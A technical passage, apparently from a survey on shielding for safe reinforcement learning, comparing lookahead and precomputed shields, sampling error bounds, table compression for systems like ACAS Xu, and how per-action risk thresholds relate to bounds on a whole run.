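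The tests covered 43 safety properties, such as not letting the gun overheat in the shooting game Assault. With the shield looking five steps ahead, two existing agents satisfied all the properties that depend only on the last few actions, without further training. But with or without the shield, one agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and the other violated 21. In Bowling, for example, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins, so a check five steps ahead comes too late to prevent the miss.

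### Estimating risk from sampled futures

A third kind of lookahead learns its own model, so it needs neither a given model nor a simulator. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a world model, a neural network that learns from experience to predict how the environment will develop. People still have to specify which states are unsafe, but the agent learns everything else during training.

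When the agent proposes an action, the shield uses the world model to generate 512 random futures that begin with it. Each future runs for 15 steps, and additional networks estimate how likely violations are after that, which extends the horizon to 30 steps. If a large enough share of the futures contains no violation, the agent may carry out the action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses a different action.

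The resulting figure can be higher than the action risk Q_k, because the agent's own policy chooses all the later actions in these futures. In the three-state chain, the careful action in state 1 has an action risk of 0.1, but the sampled futures give a risk of 0.19 if the agent tends to choose the risky action in state 2. The estimate can never be lower than the action risk, apart from errors in sampling and in the model. It also changes as the agent learns, so an action that the shield blocks early in training may pass later.

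Sampling adds an error of its own. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability, and β the acceptable chance that the actual error is larger. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives a sufficient number of futures m:

m ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

This formula applies if the futures come from an exact model. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli reserve half of ε for the model's errors. The sampling error must then stay below ε/2, which requires four times as many futures. The table shows the results for several values of ε.

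| Largest error ε | Exact model, 95% confidence | Exact model, 99.9% confidence | Learned model, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 381 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,521 | 2,952 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 38,005 | 73,778 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 3,800,452 | 7,377,759 |

The number of futures needed does not depend on the number of states, so sampling suits very large environments. It doesn't depend on the horizon either, although longer futures take more time to generate. Raising the confidence requires relatively few additional futures, but reducing the error by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many.

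Hoeffding's inequality holds for any risk, but it requires more samples than necessary when the risk is close to 0. If none of 2,995 futures sampled from an exact model contains a violation, we can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 0.001, because an action with a risk of 0.001 or more would produce no violations less than 5 percent of the time. This test needs far fewer samples than estimating the risk to within 0.001, but it only helps with actions that are almost perfectly safe.

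The shield's threshold also has to allow for sampling error. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes two options. Tightening the limit by ε blocks dangerous actions that an unlucky sample would otherwise let through, but it also blocks some acceptable ones. Loosening the limit by ε has the opposite effect. Goodall and Belardinelli tightened it. Their target was a safety probability of at least 0.9 with ε = 0.09, so the shield allows an action only if at least 99 percent of the sampled futures are safe, which means at most 5 of the 512 can contain a violation. An action with a true risk of 0.05 would meet the target, but about 26 of its futures would contain a violation, so the shield would almost always block it.

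With 512 futures and ε = 0.09, the formula for an exact model gives β = 0.0005. For a learned model, β rises to 0.25. Only an overestimate of safety is dangerous, and the chance of one is at most half of β, or about 0.13. This is close to the roughly 0.1 that Goodall and Belardinelli state for their settings. The calculation covers at most the first 15 steps, because the estimates for later steps come from networks whose accuracy the formula does not account for.

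In all five Atari games tested, the agent with a shield committed fewer violations during training than the same agent without one. The reduction ranged from 21 percent in the racing game Enduro to 97 percent in KungFuMaster, where violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936 over ten million steps. The agent's best scores were about the same or higher with the shield. In Enduro, however, the shielded agent still committed 132,147 violations, or one every 76 steps on average. The world model and the backup policy start out untrained, so the shield offers little protection early on. Goodall and Belardinelli ran each experiment only once, which makes the smaller reductions uncertain.

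In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) changed the sampled futures so that the backup policy makes every choice after the proposed action. If the backup policy is the safest possible, the samples estimate the k-step action risk. If it is less safe, they estimate a higher value. This can make the shield block more actions than necessary, but does not make it underestimate the risk. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine with limited oxygen rescues divers, the new method achieved higher scores than the 2023 shield and a low rate of violations, averaged over five runs.

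The confidence level applies to a single check, and a run may involve thousands. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore add up the failure probabilities of all the checks in a run. For 1,000 checks with β = 0.05 each, the sum is 50, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping the total at 0.05 requires β = 0.00005 and almost three times as many futures for each check.

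## Storage and computing time compared

Whether a stored shield or a lookahead check needs fewer computing resources depends mainly on how many decision states the model has and how often the agent must decide.

### The size of a table

An uncompressed table takes up

decision states × actions per state × bits per entry

The safety-relevant model that Jansen and colleagues used for PAC-MAN has about 10^12 states, and the player can move in up to four directions. A table that uses one bit per action to record only whether the shield allows it takes 4 · 10^12 bits, or 0.5 terabytes. Storing each action's risk as a four-byte number instead takes 16 terabytes.

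Both figures are upper estimates. They include states in which a ghost moves next, for which the shield needs no entries. With four ghosts, the player moves next in only one state out of five, which reduces the figures to 0.1 and 3.2 terabytes. Corridors with two exits instead of four reduce them further, but a table of risks would still be far too large for an ordinary computer's memory.

Treating the ghosts separately makes a much bigger difference. A maze with 250 open positions has 250⁵ ≈ 10¹² arrangements of the player and four ghosts, but only 250² = 62,500 arrangements of the player and one ghost. With four actions and four bytes per risk, the table for one ghost takes 1 megabyte, so four ghosts with different habits need 4 megabytes. The PAC-MAN shield worked this way and, as Könighofer and colleagues note, combined the results during the game, although the combined figure can be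 lower than the true risk.

### Storing risks or only permissions

Storing one bit per entry instead of a four-byte risk makes the table 32 times smaller, but an operator must rebuild it to change the threshold.

A shield that stores only single bits also can't combine the risks from several adversaries. With λ = 0.05, a move that carries a risk of 0.04 from each of two ghosts passes both separate tests. The combined risk of 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.0016 = 0.0784 exceeds the threshold, but the shield can't calculate it from two permissions. Single bits can still provide a fallback where no action meets the threshold, because the designer can mark the safest action as permitted before discarding the risks.

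Intermediate formats can use two bits per action to record which of three fixed thresholds a risk meets, or one or two bytes to hold a rounded risk. With rounded risks, an absolute threshold stays safe if the designer always rounds up. One byte with equal steps has a spacing of about 0.004, which is too coarse for a threshold of 0.001, so the steps should be finer near zero. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that two-byte numbers caused no appreciable loss of performance in an earlier aircraft system.

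### Total computing work

Building a stored shield requires checking every decision state once. An online lookahead check covers only the states the agent reaches, but without a cache it repeats the computation on every visit.

In the largest PAC-MAN run, Storm took 19,941 seconds for 269,426 calls, or about 0.07 seconds per call on one processor core. In the three smaller mazes, the average was between 0.07 and 0.18 seconds. The slowest calls may have taken much longer.

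With four ghosts and four directions, running the same analysis during the game would take 4 calls per decision if one call covers all directions, or 16 if each direction needs its own. Each decision would then take between 0.3 and 1.2 seconds, which is too slow for an arcade game but fast enough for a forklift that needs several seconds to reach the next crossing. The calls are independent, so a four-core processor could cut the time to about a quarter.

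Könighofer and colleagues contrast their Snake shield, which needed less than a second for horizons of up to 17, with the PAC-MAN table, which took roughly six hours, but the first time is for a single decision and the second is for a whole table. At four calls per decision, about 67,000 lookahead decisions would take as long as computing the table. A robot that makes 500 decisions a day would take four and a half months to reach that number, but a learning agent can pass it in one training run. Könighofer and colleagues trained their deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps, and a check of this kind at every step would take 22 hours in total.

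Precomputing a complete table becomes impractical if the shield has to consider all adversaries together. The PAC-MAN model has about 2 · 10^11 decision states. At 0.07 seconds per state, computing the table would take more than 400 years on one core, even if a call with four ghosts took no longer than a call with one. Only a lookahead check could then cover the whole maze, and only if the part of the model within the horizon is small enough to analyse in time.

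A long horizon is a weaker argument against tables. In Snake, each calculation took over ten seconds on average at a horizon close to 30. Könighofer and colleagues conclude from this that a table for thousands of decision states would take days and is therefore infeasible, whereas a factory robot whose tasks last minutes could still look ahead. But at ten seconds per state, a single core can process 8,640 states a day. A few days of preparation would probably disrupt a factory less than a robot that sometimes waits minutes at a crossing.

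### Caching

A lookahead check can cache its results and reuse them when the agent returns to the same state. The cache gradually comes to hold the part of the table that the agent uses. Each entry must identify its state, which takes five bytes in a model with 10^12 states. With four risks of four bytes each, an entry takes 21 bytes, so a million visited states fit into about 21 megabytes.

How much time a cache saves depends on how often states recur. Exact repeats are rare if a state records the positions of five agents, but common if the shield treats each adversary separately and there are only 62,500 pairs of positions. A cache does not shorten the longest delay, because the first visit to a state still requires the full calculation. When the model's probabilities change, the shield has to discard every cached result that depends on them.

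A cache of lookahead results should store the number of steps each value covers. In a ten-step check, the value for a state four steps ahead covers only the remaining six steps. Könighofer and colleagues reuse such values when they update the shield on the way to a crossing, which is correct because the end of the horizon has not moved. At the next decision the horizon reaches further, and the old values may be too low because the risk of harm can only grow with the number of steps. With an absolute threshold, a cached value is a safe substitute only if it covers at least as many steps as the new check requires.

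### Measured memory and speed

Heck and colleagues measured the memory use and speed of eight shields on four models. Five are simple shields, which compare stored risks with a threshold and at most keep a running total. The other three are constructed shields, which hold a list of choices that are safe in combination. The list depends on the history of the run in two of these shields and only on the current state in the third. One of the history-dependent shields extends its list between episodes. Heck and colleagues call it an online shield, although it does not look ahead.

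| Model | States | Simple shields, MB | History-dependent shields, MB | Constructed shield without history, MB | Queries per second, simple | Queries per second, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 2.1–6.3 | 40.1–72.3 | 42.3 | 1,900–2,700 | 1,800–2,100 |
| Power management | 797 | 1.2–4.1 | 362.1–391.1 | 26.5 | 2,400–3,000 | 1,600–2,500 |
| Drone, small | 1,859 | 1.6–4.1 | 228.6–431.6 | 193.9 | 1,800–2,700 | 700–1,600 |
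| Drone, large | 87,000 | 9.5–13.8 | 98.8–126.4 | 116.5 | 1,500–2,200 | 900–1,800 |

All of these shields would run on an ordinary laptop. Even the slowest processed 700 queries per second, including the time spent simulating the environment. Computing the minimal risks beforehand took less than a second for every model.

The memory figures can't reliably predict how much memory larger models would need. The corridor has only 15 states, so its risks would fit into a few kilobytes, and most of the measured 2 to 6 megabytes must come from the software. The PAC-MAN model has about ten million times as many states as the largest model measured. The largest simple shield used about 160 bytes per state, and at that rate 10^12 states would need 160 terabytes.

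The memory that the history-dependent shields need depends less on the size of the model than on the variety of situations the agent encounters. They needed up to 391 megabytes for a model with 797 states, but at most 126 megabytes for one with 87,000 states. In the worst case, memory grows in proportion to the number of queries. The shield that extends its list also becomes slower as episodes get longer, so it may be slower on long missions than in short test episodes.

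### Compressing a table exactly

Neighbouring states often permit the same actions, so a table usually contains a lot of repetition. A decision tree reduces this repetition by testing conditions on the state, such as whether the nearest car is less than 20 metres away, and storing the permitted actions once for all states that reach the same leaf. Rieder and colleagues build trees without classification errors, mainly so that people can understand why a shield blocks an action. *Uppaal Coshy* divides a continuous state space into small cells, merges neighbouring cells with identical permissions into larger boxes, and stores the boxes as a tree.

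| Shield | Source | Entries before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | Rieder and colleagues | 3,553 | 113 nodes |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | Rieder and colleagues | 8,355 | 18 nodes |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | Rieder and colleagues | 232,216 | 555 nodes |
| Bouncing ball | *Uppaal Coshy* | 1,430,000 | 2,972 boxes |
| Voltage converter | *Uppaal Coshy* | 136,800 | 571 boxes |
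| Random walk | *Uppaal Coshy* | 40,000 | 60 boxes |

The merging took between 1.5 and 53 seconds, much less than calculating the shields beforehand. A node takes more memory than a table entry, but this hardly matters when there are hundreds of times fewer nodes than entries. The highway shields permit no risk, and a shield with a risk threshold above zero may have more complicated boundaries.

Changing the variables can save even more. The bouncing-ball shield originally described the ball by its position and velocity. Replacing position with mechanical energy reduced the number of cells from 1,430,000 to 1,300 and the computing time from 218 seconds to 5. Merging then reduced the 1,300 cells to 79 boxes.

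Compression does not always make a controller smaller. *dtControl 2.0* (2021), which presents a tool for turning controllers into decision trees, includes a controller with 241 states whose smallest tree has 373 nodes. A PAC-MAN controller with 232 states needed 33 nodes as a decision tree but 330 as a binary decision diagram.

A binary decision diagram encodes each state as a string of bits and branches on one bit at a time. Branches that lead to identical decisions share the rest of their path. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) applies this method to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that recommends either no manoeuvre or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its tables hold a score for each option, which its developers calculated from an MDP. The scores also penalise unnecessary alerts, so they don't measure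 risk alone, but the tables have the same form as a stored shield.

ACAS Xu uses five tables of 944 megabytes each, one for each previous recommendation. Boniol and colleagues replaced them with diagrams of 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and confirmed that the recommendations are identical in every state. Most of the reduction comes from storing recommendations instead of scores. Each table covers about 90 million states, and three bits are enough to record one of five recommendations, so a plain table of recommendations would take 34 megabytes, 12 to 19 times as much as a diagram. Without scores, the diagrams can handle only one approaching aircraft, because ACAS Xu combines the scores for several aircraft to choose a manoeuvre. A shield that stores only permissions has the same problem with several adversaries.

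Lookups were also faster in the diagram, averaging 0.45 microseconds on a desktop computer, compared with 123 microseconds in the original table. Even a lookup in the original table was about 600 times faster than an average model-checking call in the largest PAC-MAN run, though the two were timed on different machines.

Exact compression preserves any guarantee the table had, along with its flaws. Boniol and colleagues used the diagrams to check ten safety and operating rules that earlier researchers had tested on neural versions of ACAS Xu, and found that the original tables violated four of them. In *Uppaal Coshy*, the permissions come from simulations rather than a proof. None of the 10,000 test runs with each shield was unsafe, but merging cannot turn this evidence into a guarantee. Compression also doesn't reduce the work of computing the original table.

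### Neural networks in place of tables

A neural network can be even smaller, but it only approximates the table. Julian and colleagues started from an ACAS Xu table with 120 million states and five scores per state, which the developers had already reduced to 1/180 of its original size by removing most of the grid points. At four bytes per score, the reduced table takes up 2.4 gigabytes. The networks took up 2.4 megabytes. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes, which also only approximated the scores, chose a different action from the table in more than 6 percent of states.

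Julian and colleagues tested the networks in millions of simulated encounters. The networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one. Boniol and colleagues compared five networks from a widely used ACAS Xu set with the tables state by state, and the results were less favourable. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of the states that required no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those that did. Both results can hold because the best and second-best options often have similar scores, so a different choice may do little harm. But a good average in simulation does not rule out rare, dangerous errors. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed how aircraft would move if they followed the networks' advice. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed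 perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight.

A lossy replacement therefore needs its own proof. One way to provide it is to compare the network with the table in every state and list the states where they differ. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified, open-source versions of the aircraft systems. The software checks the list first and uses the network only if the state is not there. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97 percent of the data. The network and list together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The full systems have up to 10,000 times more states, so these savings may not be enough.

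The comparison takes about three minutes for a table of 120 million states, based on the 1.6 microseconds that Boniol and colleagues measured for an average network query. But it covers only the grid points, and a real aircraft is almost always between them. The software therefore has to round its measurements to the grid before it queries the network, because otherwise the network receives inputs that nobody has checked.

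A shield could use a shorter list of exceptions, containing only the states where the network permits an action that the table blocks or leaves the agent with no permitted action. If the network blocks an action that the table permits, the agent has fewer choices, but any bound that holds for every sequence of permitted actions still holds, as long as each state keeps at least one permitted action.

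## From a threshold on each action to a bound on the whole run

A safety claim about a deployed agent usually concerns the whole run, for example that the probability of a collision during a mission is at most 5 percent. A threshold on each action does not directly support such a claim, because the action risk Q(s, a) assumes that the agent makes the safest choice at every later step, while the shield allows any choice that meets the threshold.

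### Why permitted risks add up

In the three-state chain, a shield with a relative threshold of δ = 0.5 allows the risky action in both state 1 and state 2, because 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.095 is below the minimal risk of 0.1. An agent that takes the risky action in both states comes to harm with probability 0.271.

With δ = 0.5, each single decision at most doubles the minimal risk, but the run as a whole does not keep to that limit. An absolute threshold of λ = 0.2 has the same problem, since it also allows both risky actions. Neither shield blocks anything in this chain, so the run is as dangerous as it would be without a shield. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every target for the run, both strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the shield permits a series of choices that no policy meeting the target could include.

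Jansen and colleagues prove that every action has the same minimal risk with the shield as without it, since the shield always allows the safest action. The theorem therefore describes only the safest agent that could operate under the shield, and doesn't bound the risk of a run by a less careful agent. It holds even for δ = 0, when the shield allows every action.

More recent shields of this kind have the same limitation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its threshold ignores past risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that keeping no record of earlier decisions makes the shield easier to compute.

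### Three bounds for N decisions

A threshold does limit the risk of a run if the number of decisions is limited. Let W_n(s) be the highest probability of harm from state s if the agent makes n more decisions under the shield and the safest choices after that. Then W_0(s) = V(s), and in every state that is not bad

W_n(s) = max over permitted a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · W_{n−1}(s′)

The run bound for a run of N decisions starting in s0 is W_N(s0). The proofs below assume an accurate model and risks computed without a time limit. They rely on the shield's limit on Q(s, a), which is the average of V(s′) over the outcomes of taking action a in state s.

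**Relative rule.** If δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for every permitted action, then W_N(s0) ≤ V(s0)/δ^N. The claim is true for n = 0. If it is true for n − 1, then every permitted action satisfies

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · W_{n−1}(s′) ≤ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)/δ^{n−1} = Q(s, a)/δ^{n−1} ≤ V(s)/δ^n

A shield can instead use an additive rule, which allows an action if Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) + ε for a fixed allowance ε. Heck and colleagues use a rule of this type as a baseline, and the risk exceeded the target in several of their tests. The rule gives the bound W_N(s0) ≤ V(s0) + Nε, which follows by induction. If W_{n−1}(s′) ≤ V(s′) + (n − 1)ε in every state, then averaging over the outcomes of a permitted action gives at most Q(s, a) + (n − 1)ε, which is at most V(s) + nε.

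Under the absolute rule, if Q(s, a) ≤ λ for every permitted action and the agent never needs the fallback, then W_N(s0) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^N. The proof is by induction on the number of decisions, n. Bad states have V = 1, so the probability that the next action immediately causes harm is at most Q(s, a) ≤ λ. This proves the bound for n = 1. For n > 1, if the next action causes no immediate harm, the agent survives the remaining n − 1 decisions with probability at least (1 − λ)^{n−1} by the induction hypothesis. It therefore survives all n with probability at least (1 − λ)^n.

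The condition about the fallback can be relaxed if the fallback is always the safest action. In that case

W_n(s) ≤ 1 − (1 − V(s)) · (1 − λ)^n

The proof is again by induction. Averaging the bound for n − 1 over the outcomes of an action gives 1 − (1 − Q(s, a)) · (1 − λ)^{n−1}. For a permitted action, Q(s, a) is at most λ, and for the fallback it equals V(s), so the result is within the bound for n in both cases.

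The chain has two decisions, since state 3 offers no choice. With δ = 0.5, the relative bound is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The smallest additive allowance that permits the risky action is ε = 0.09, which gives a bound of 0.1 + 2 · 0.09 = 0.28. The smallest absolute threshold that permits it is λ = 0.19, which gives 1 − 0.81² = 0.344. The true worst case is 0.271, below all three bounds. The additive bound is closest because it overestimates only by counting the second added risk in full, even though the agent may not survive to take it.

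For a stored shield, a model checker can compute W_N(s0) directly by running the recursion over the permitted actions. The result is exactly 0.271 in the chain, and it is generally a tighter bound than the formulas give. This computation needs the shield's decision in every state the agent could reach, so it is rarely possible when the model is too large for a table.

### What the bounds allow in practice

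With λ = 0.01, the risk over a run of 100 decisions can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, if the agent takes an action with a 1 percent chance of immediate harm at every decision. Limiting the risk to 5 percent over the same run requires a λ of about 0.0005.

The next table shows the settings that keep the risk of a run at or below 5 percent if the minimal risk at the start is 0.001.

| Decisions N | Relative rule: δ at least | Additive rule: ε at most | Absolute rule: λ at most |
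|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.677 | 0.0049 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.962 | 0.00049 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.9961 | 0.000049 | 0.00005 |

The relative rule is the most sensitive to the length of the run because its bound grows exponentially. With δ = 0.9 and a minimal risk of 0.001 at the start, the bound exceeds 1 after 66 decisions. The minimal risk can actually grow this fast if each state offers a safest action that ends the run and another action that leads to a state whose minimal risk is 1/0.9 times as high. The relative rule allows the second action every time, and 65 such steps raise the minimal risk from 0.001 to 0.94.

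If the minimal risk at the start is 0, the relative bound is also 0, however long the run. This guarantee restricts which choices are allowed. All four models that Heck and colleagues tested start with a minimal risk of 0, and the relative rule permitted no risky choice in any of them, whatever the value of δ.

Taking the safest action does not raise any of these bounds, so N only has to count the other decisions. A robot that makes 1,000 decisions but has a real choice in only 20 of them can use the bound for N = 20. If N includes the safest actions, the absolute formula gives too high a bound. For example, in the chain with λ = 0.1, only the careful action passes the check, and the risk of the run is 0.1. With N = 2 the formula gives 0.19, because the checks in states 1 and 2 both include the danger in state 3.

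The threshold can also change between steps. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli use absolute thresholds that sum to at most a target ε for the run. For a run of T steps, each threshold can be ε/T, which they consider too cautious in most cases. For a run without a fixed end, they suggest 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) at step t, counting from 0. With a target of 0.05, this allows a risk of 0.03 at the first step but only 0.000003 at the hundredth, so an agent on a long run soon has to choose actions with almost no risk.

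Their theorem states that the run then stays within ε if the backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε. This is not quite right, because the additive argument only bounds the run's risk by the backup policy's starting risk plus the sum of the thresholds. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the run has two steps, each with a threshold of 0.025. At the first step, the only action causes harm with probability 0.04, so it fails the test, but the backup policy has to take it anyway. At the second step, the agent could avoid all risk but chooses an action with a risk of 0.02, which passes. The risk of the run is 0.04 + 0.96 · 0.02 = 0.0592, which is above ε.

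### What changes with a limited horizon

If a shield counts only harm within the next k steps, the risk of an action is the average of V_{k−1}(s′) over the possible next states s′. But when the agent reaches s′, the next check looks k steps ahead from there and compares the available actions with V_k(s′), which may be much higher. The proofs for the relative and additive rules rely on an upper bound on the average of V_k(s′), which a k-step check doesn't provide.

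The additive bound can be repaired if the difference is small. Let g be the largest value of V_k(s) − V_{k−1}(s) in any state. Each decision can then add up to g to the risk in addition to ε, so the probability of harm within N steps is at most

V_k(s0) + N(ε + g)

A designer who computes a table for the whole model gets g without extra computation, because g is the largest change in the last round of value iteration. A lookahead check covers only part of the model, so it cannot establish g for the rest.

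The absolute bound still holds for harm within N steps, because even the shortest horizon includes immediate harm. But it now requires that the agent never need the fallback. The relaxed version no longer applies, since its proof relied on the average of V(s′).

For a mission of fixed length, the horizon can count down with the remaining steps. A check with m steps left then limits the average of V_{m−1}(s′), the value the next check uses, so the relative and additive proofs work again. Keeping k fixed at the mission length is not enough. Suppose a drone on a 20-step mission has made its first move. It can hover safely for the remaining 19 steps, but one step later it would crash with probability 0.5. It could also take a shortcut with a 0.5 chance of crashing immediately. A check with k = 20 assigns both actions a risk of 0.5, so even the strictest relative rule allows the shortcut. With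 k = 19, hovering has a risk of 0, so the same rule blocks the shortcut.

If each lookahead check covers only the steps remaining in the run, it takes less computation than the one before. A stored shield needs a separate table for every number of remaining steps, which means 20 tables for this mission.

### A dead end longer than the horizon

A limited horizon causes the most damage when harm becomes unavoidable long before it occurs. Suppose a robot at a junction can take an open road or enter a tunnel where it can neither stop nor turn around. The tunnel ends in a shaft, and the robot falls into the shaft on the twelfth step after leaving the junction, so the true risk of entering the tunnel is 1.

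With k = 5, the check at the junction returns 0 for both options, so the shield lets the robot into the tunnel even with the strictest settings of δ = 1, ε = 0 or λ = 0. The check keeps returning 0 for the first six steps in the tunnel. After the seventh step, the shaft is five steps away and the minimal risk jumps to 1. By then the robot has only one action left. The relative and additive rules allow it because it is the safest action, and the absolute rule uses it as the fallback. A horizon of 11 would still have let the robot enter the tunnel, but a horizon of 12 would have stopped it.

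A stored shield with k = 5 would make the same mistake, because its table also lists a risk of 0 for entering the tunnel. Computing risks in advance does not extend the horizon. The PAC-MAN shield that let the ghosts surround the player was also stored, with a horizon of ten steps.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures the effect in five environments. A model checker computed the shields from a learned model and updated them between episodes. In "crossroads", the agent chooses once between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The shield used an absolute threshold of 0.05. The figures are averages over 100 training runs.

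| Horizon | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, agents with horizons of up to 75 had the same results as an agent with no shield. If the danger were spread evenly along the road, it would exceed the threshold within a dozen steps, so most of it probably lies near the end. In gravity, each increase in the horizon revealed more of the danger, which made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

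The horizon made little difference in the other three environments. In "aircraft", where an episode lasts only 20 steps, about 8 percent of episodes were unsafe at every horizon. This is above the threshold of 0.05 for each action but below the bound for the whole run. Over 20 decisions, that threshold allows a risk of up to 64 percent, even with a perfect model and no use of the fallback.

### Choosing the horizon

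Könighofer and colleagues recommend a minimum horizon that reaches just past the next decision point, but a dead end can extend over several decision points. For example, a player surrounded by ghosts may have a choice at every junction and yet no way out.

The horizon has to cover the longest time for which an agent can postpone unavoidable harm, which can be much longer than the shortest time in which harm could occur. A submarine that is too deep to surface in time might hit a rock within three steps, but it could also stay safely where it is until its oxygen runs out. The k-step minimal risk is calculated for the safest choices, so it remains 0 until k is large enough to include the step at which the oxygen runs out.

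Goodall and Belardinelli meet this requirement by assuming there is a horizon H* such that, if an action's long-run risk reaches the threshold, its risk over the next H* steps does too. An H*-step check then blocks every action that a check without a time limit would block. If the fallback also minimises long-run risk, the bound on the whole run holds again. They suggest setting H* from knowledge of the environment, or increasing it until the agent is safe enough in practice.

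As a rule of thumb, they propose taking the longest distance from the initial state to a violation in the automaton that tracks progress towards a violation. This works well for rules with a built-in time limit. For example, one of their rules in Seaquest requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the distance is about 30. For a rule such as "never hit an obstacle", the distance is a single step, which is too short to cover the braking distance.

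For smaller versions of the environment, a designer can compute the risks without a time limit and compare them with the k-step risks. A reasonable starting point for the full environment is the smallest k for which the shield permits no action whose risk without a time limit exceeds the threshold. This value may not carry over if the full environment has longer tunnels or more adversaries. If harm is certain in the long run whatever the agent does, the comparison is useless, and a countdown to the end of the mission works better.

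Extending a precomputed table's horizon by one step takes only one more pass through the model, while the time for a lookahead check can grow exponentially with the horizon. The table's advantage is smaller if the designer computes the table state by state, as Jansen and colleagues did, because each state's calculation then covers more of the model as the horizon grows. A lookahead check can also use stored long-run risks for the states at the end of its horizon instead of assuming that they are safe.

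The threshold should be set together with the horizon. An action's k-step risk can only increase with k, so a longer horizon blocks more actions at the same λ. The falling rewards in the gravity environment show how much this can reduce performance.

### Signs of a short horizon in testing

If a shield with an absolute threshold often finds no permitted action and has to use the fallback, actions it permitted earlier have led the agent into states where every action is too dangerous.

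An inaccurate model can have the same effect. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the cautious shields used the fallback most of the time before the first model update, because with so little data almost every action looked unsafe. In most environments, the rate fell after one or two updates. In the aircraft environment, it stayed high because the random movements of the other plane took longer to learn.

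The relative and additive rules always permit the safest action, so testers have no fallbacks to count, but they can record how the minimal risk changes from one state to the next. With an accurate model and no time limit, an action with risk at most λ has a probability of at most 2λ of leading to a state whose minimal risk is 0.5 or more, because a higher probability would raise the action's average risk above λ. For λ = 0.01, this should happen after no more than one in 50 permitted actions. A higher rate over many decisions means that the horizon is too short or the model is inaccurate.

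Three numbers per decision are enough to tell these causes apart: Q_k(s, a) for the action taken, and V_{k−1}(s′) and V_k(s′) for the state it led to. If the model is accurate, V_{k−1}(s′) equals Q_k(s, a) on average over many decisions, so a lasting difference between them suggests that the model is inaccurate. A large difference between V_k(s′) and V_{k−1}(s′) means harm has just come within the horizon. At the seventh step in the tunnel, the three numbers are 0, 0 and 1, so the problem is the horizon.

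These signs appear only if the agent enters a dead end during testing, and a cautious agent may never do so, so the tests should include agents that pursue rewards and ignore safety. Testers can also recalculate the risks of recorded states with a longer horizon, since there is no deadline after the run. In the tunnel, doubling the horizon to 10 reveals the danger from the second step onwards, five steps earlier than the original check did.

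## Shields that guarantee a bound for the whole run

A threshold on each action bounds the risk of a run only loosely, and the bound grows with the number of decisions. A shield can instead start from a limit ν on the probability of harm in the whole run and track the risk the agent takes. Ideally, it would keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that would have met the limit anyway. The classical shield does both for ν = 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can do both.

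### The impossibility theorem

The proof uses only five states. From the start state, the process moves to a left or a right state, each with probability 0.5. In either one, the agent can choose "stop", which always leads to a safe end state, or "go", which always leads to a harmful one.

Suppose the limit on risk is 0.5. An agent that goes in one state, left or right, and stops in the other has a risk of 0.5, so an ideal shield has to let it go in that state. An agent that goes in both states behaves in each one exactly like one of these permitted agents, so the shield never blocks it, even though it is certain to cause harm.

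The argument extends to any limit ν. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The process now moves to the left and right states with probability x each, straight to harm with probability ν − x, and otherwise to the safe end. Choosing to go in only one of the two states gives a risk of exactly ν, and choosing to go in both gives ν + x.

A shield observes only a single run, but the risk also depends on what the agent would have done on branches that the run did not take. This does not matter when ν = 0, because avoidable risk on any one branch already exceeds the limit.

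### A risk budget that the agent divides

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around the theorem by giving the shield more information. Their agent must declare in advance how it will divide the permitted risk among the possible next states.

Each state carries a risk budget b, which is the probability of harm still permitted from that point on. The run starts with b = ν. When the agent proposes an action a, it also proposes a budget b(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield allows the proposal if

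Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b

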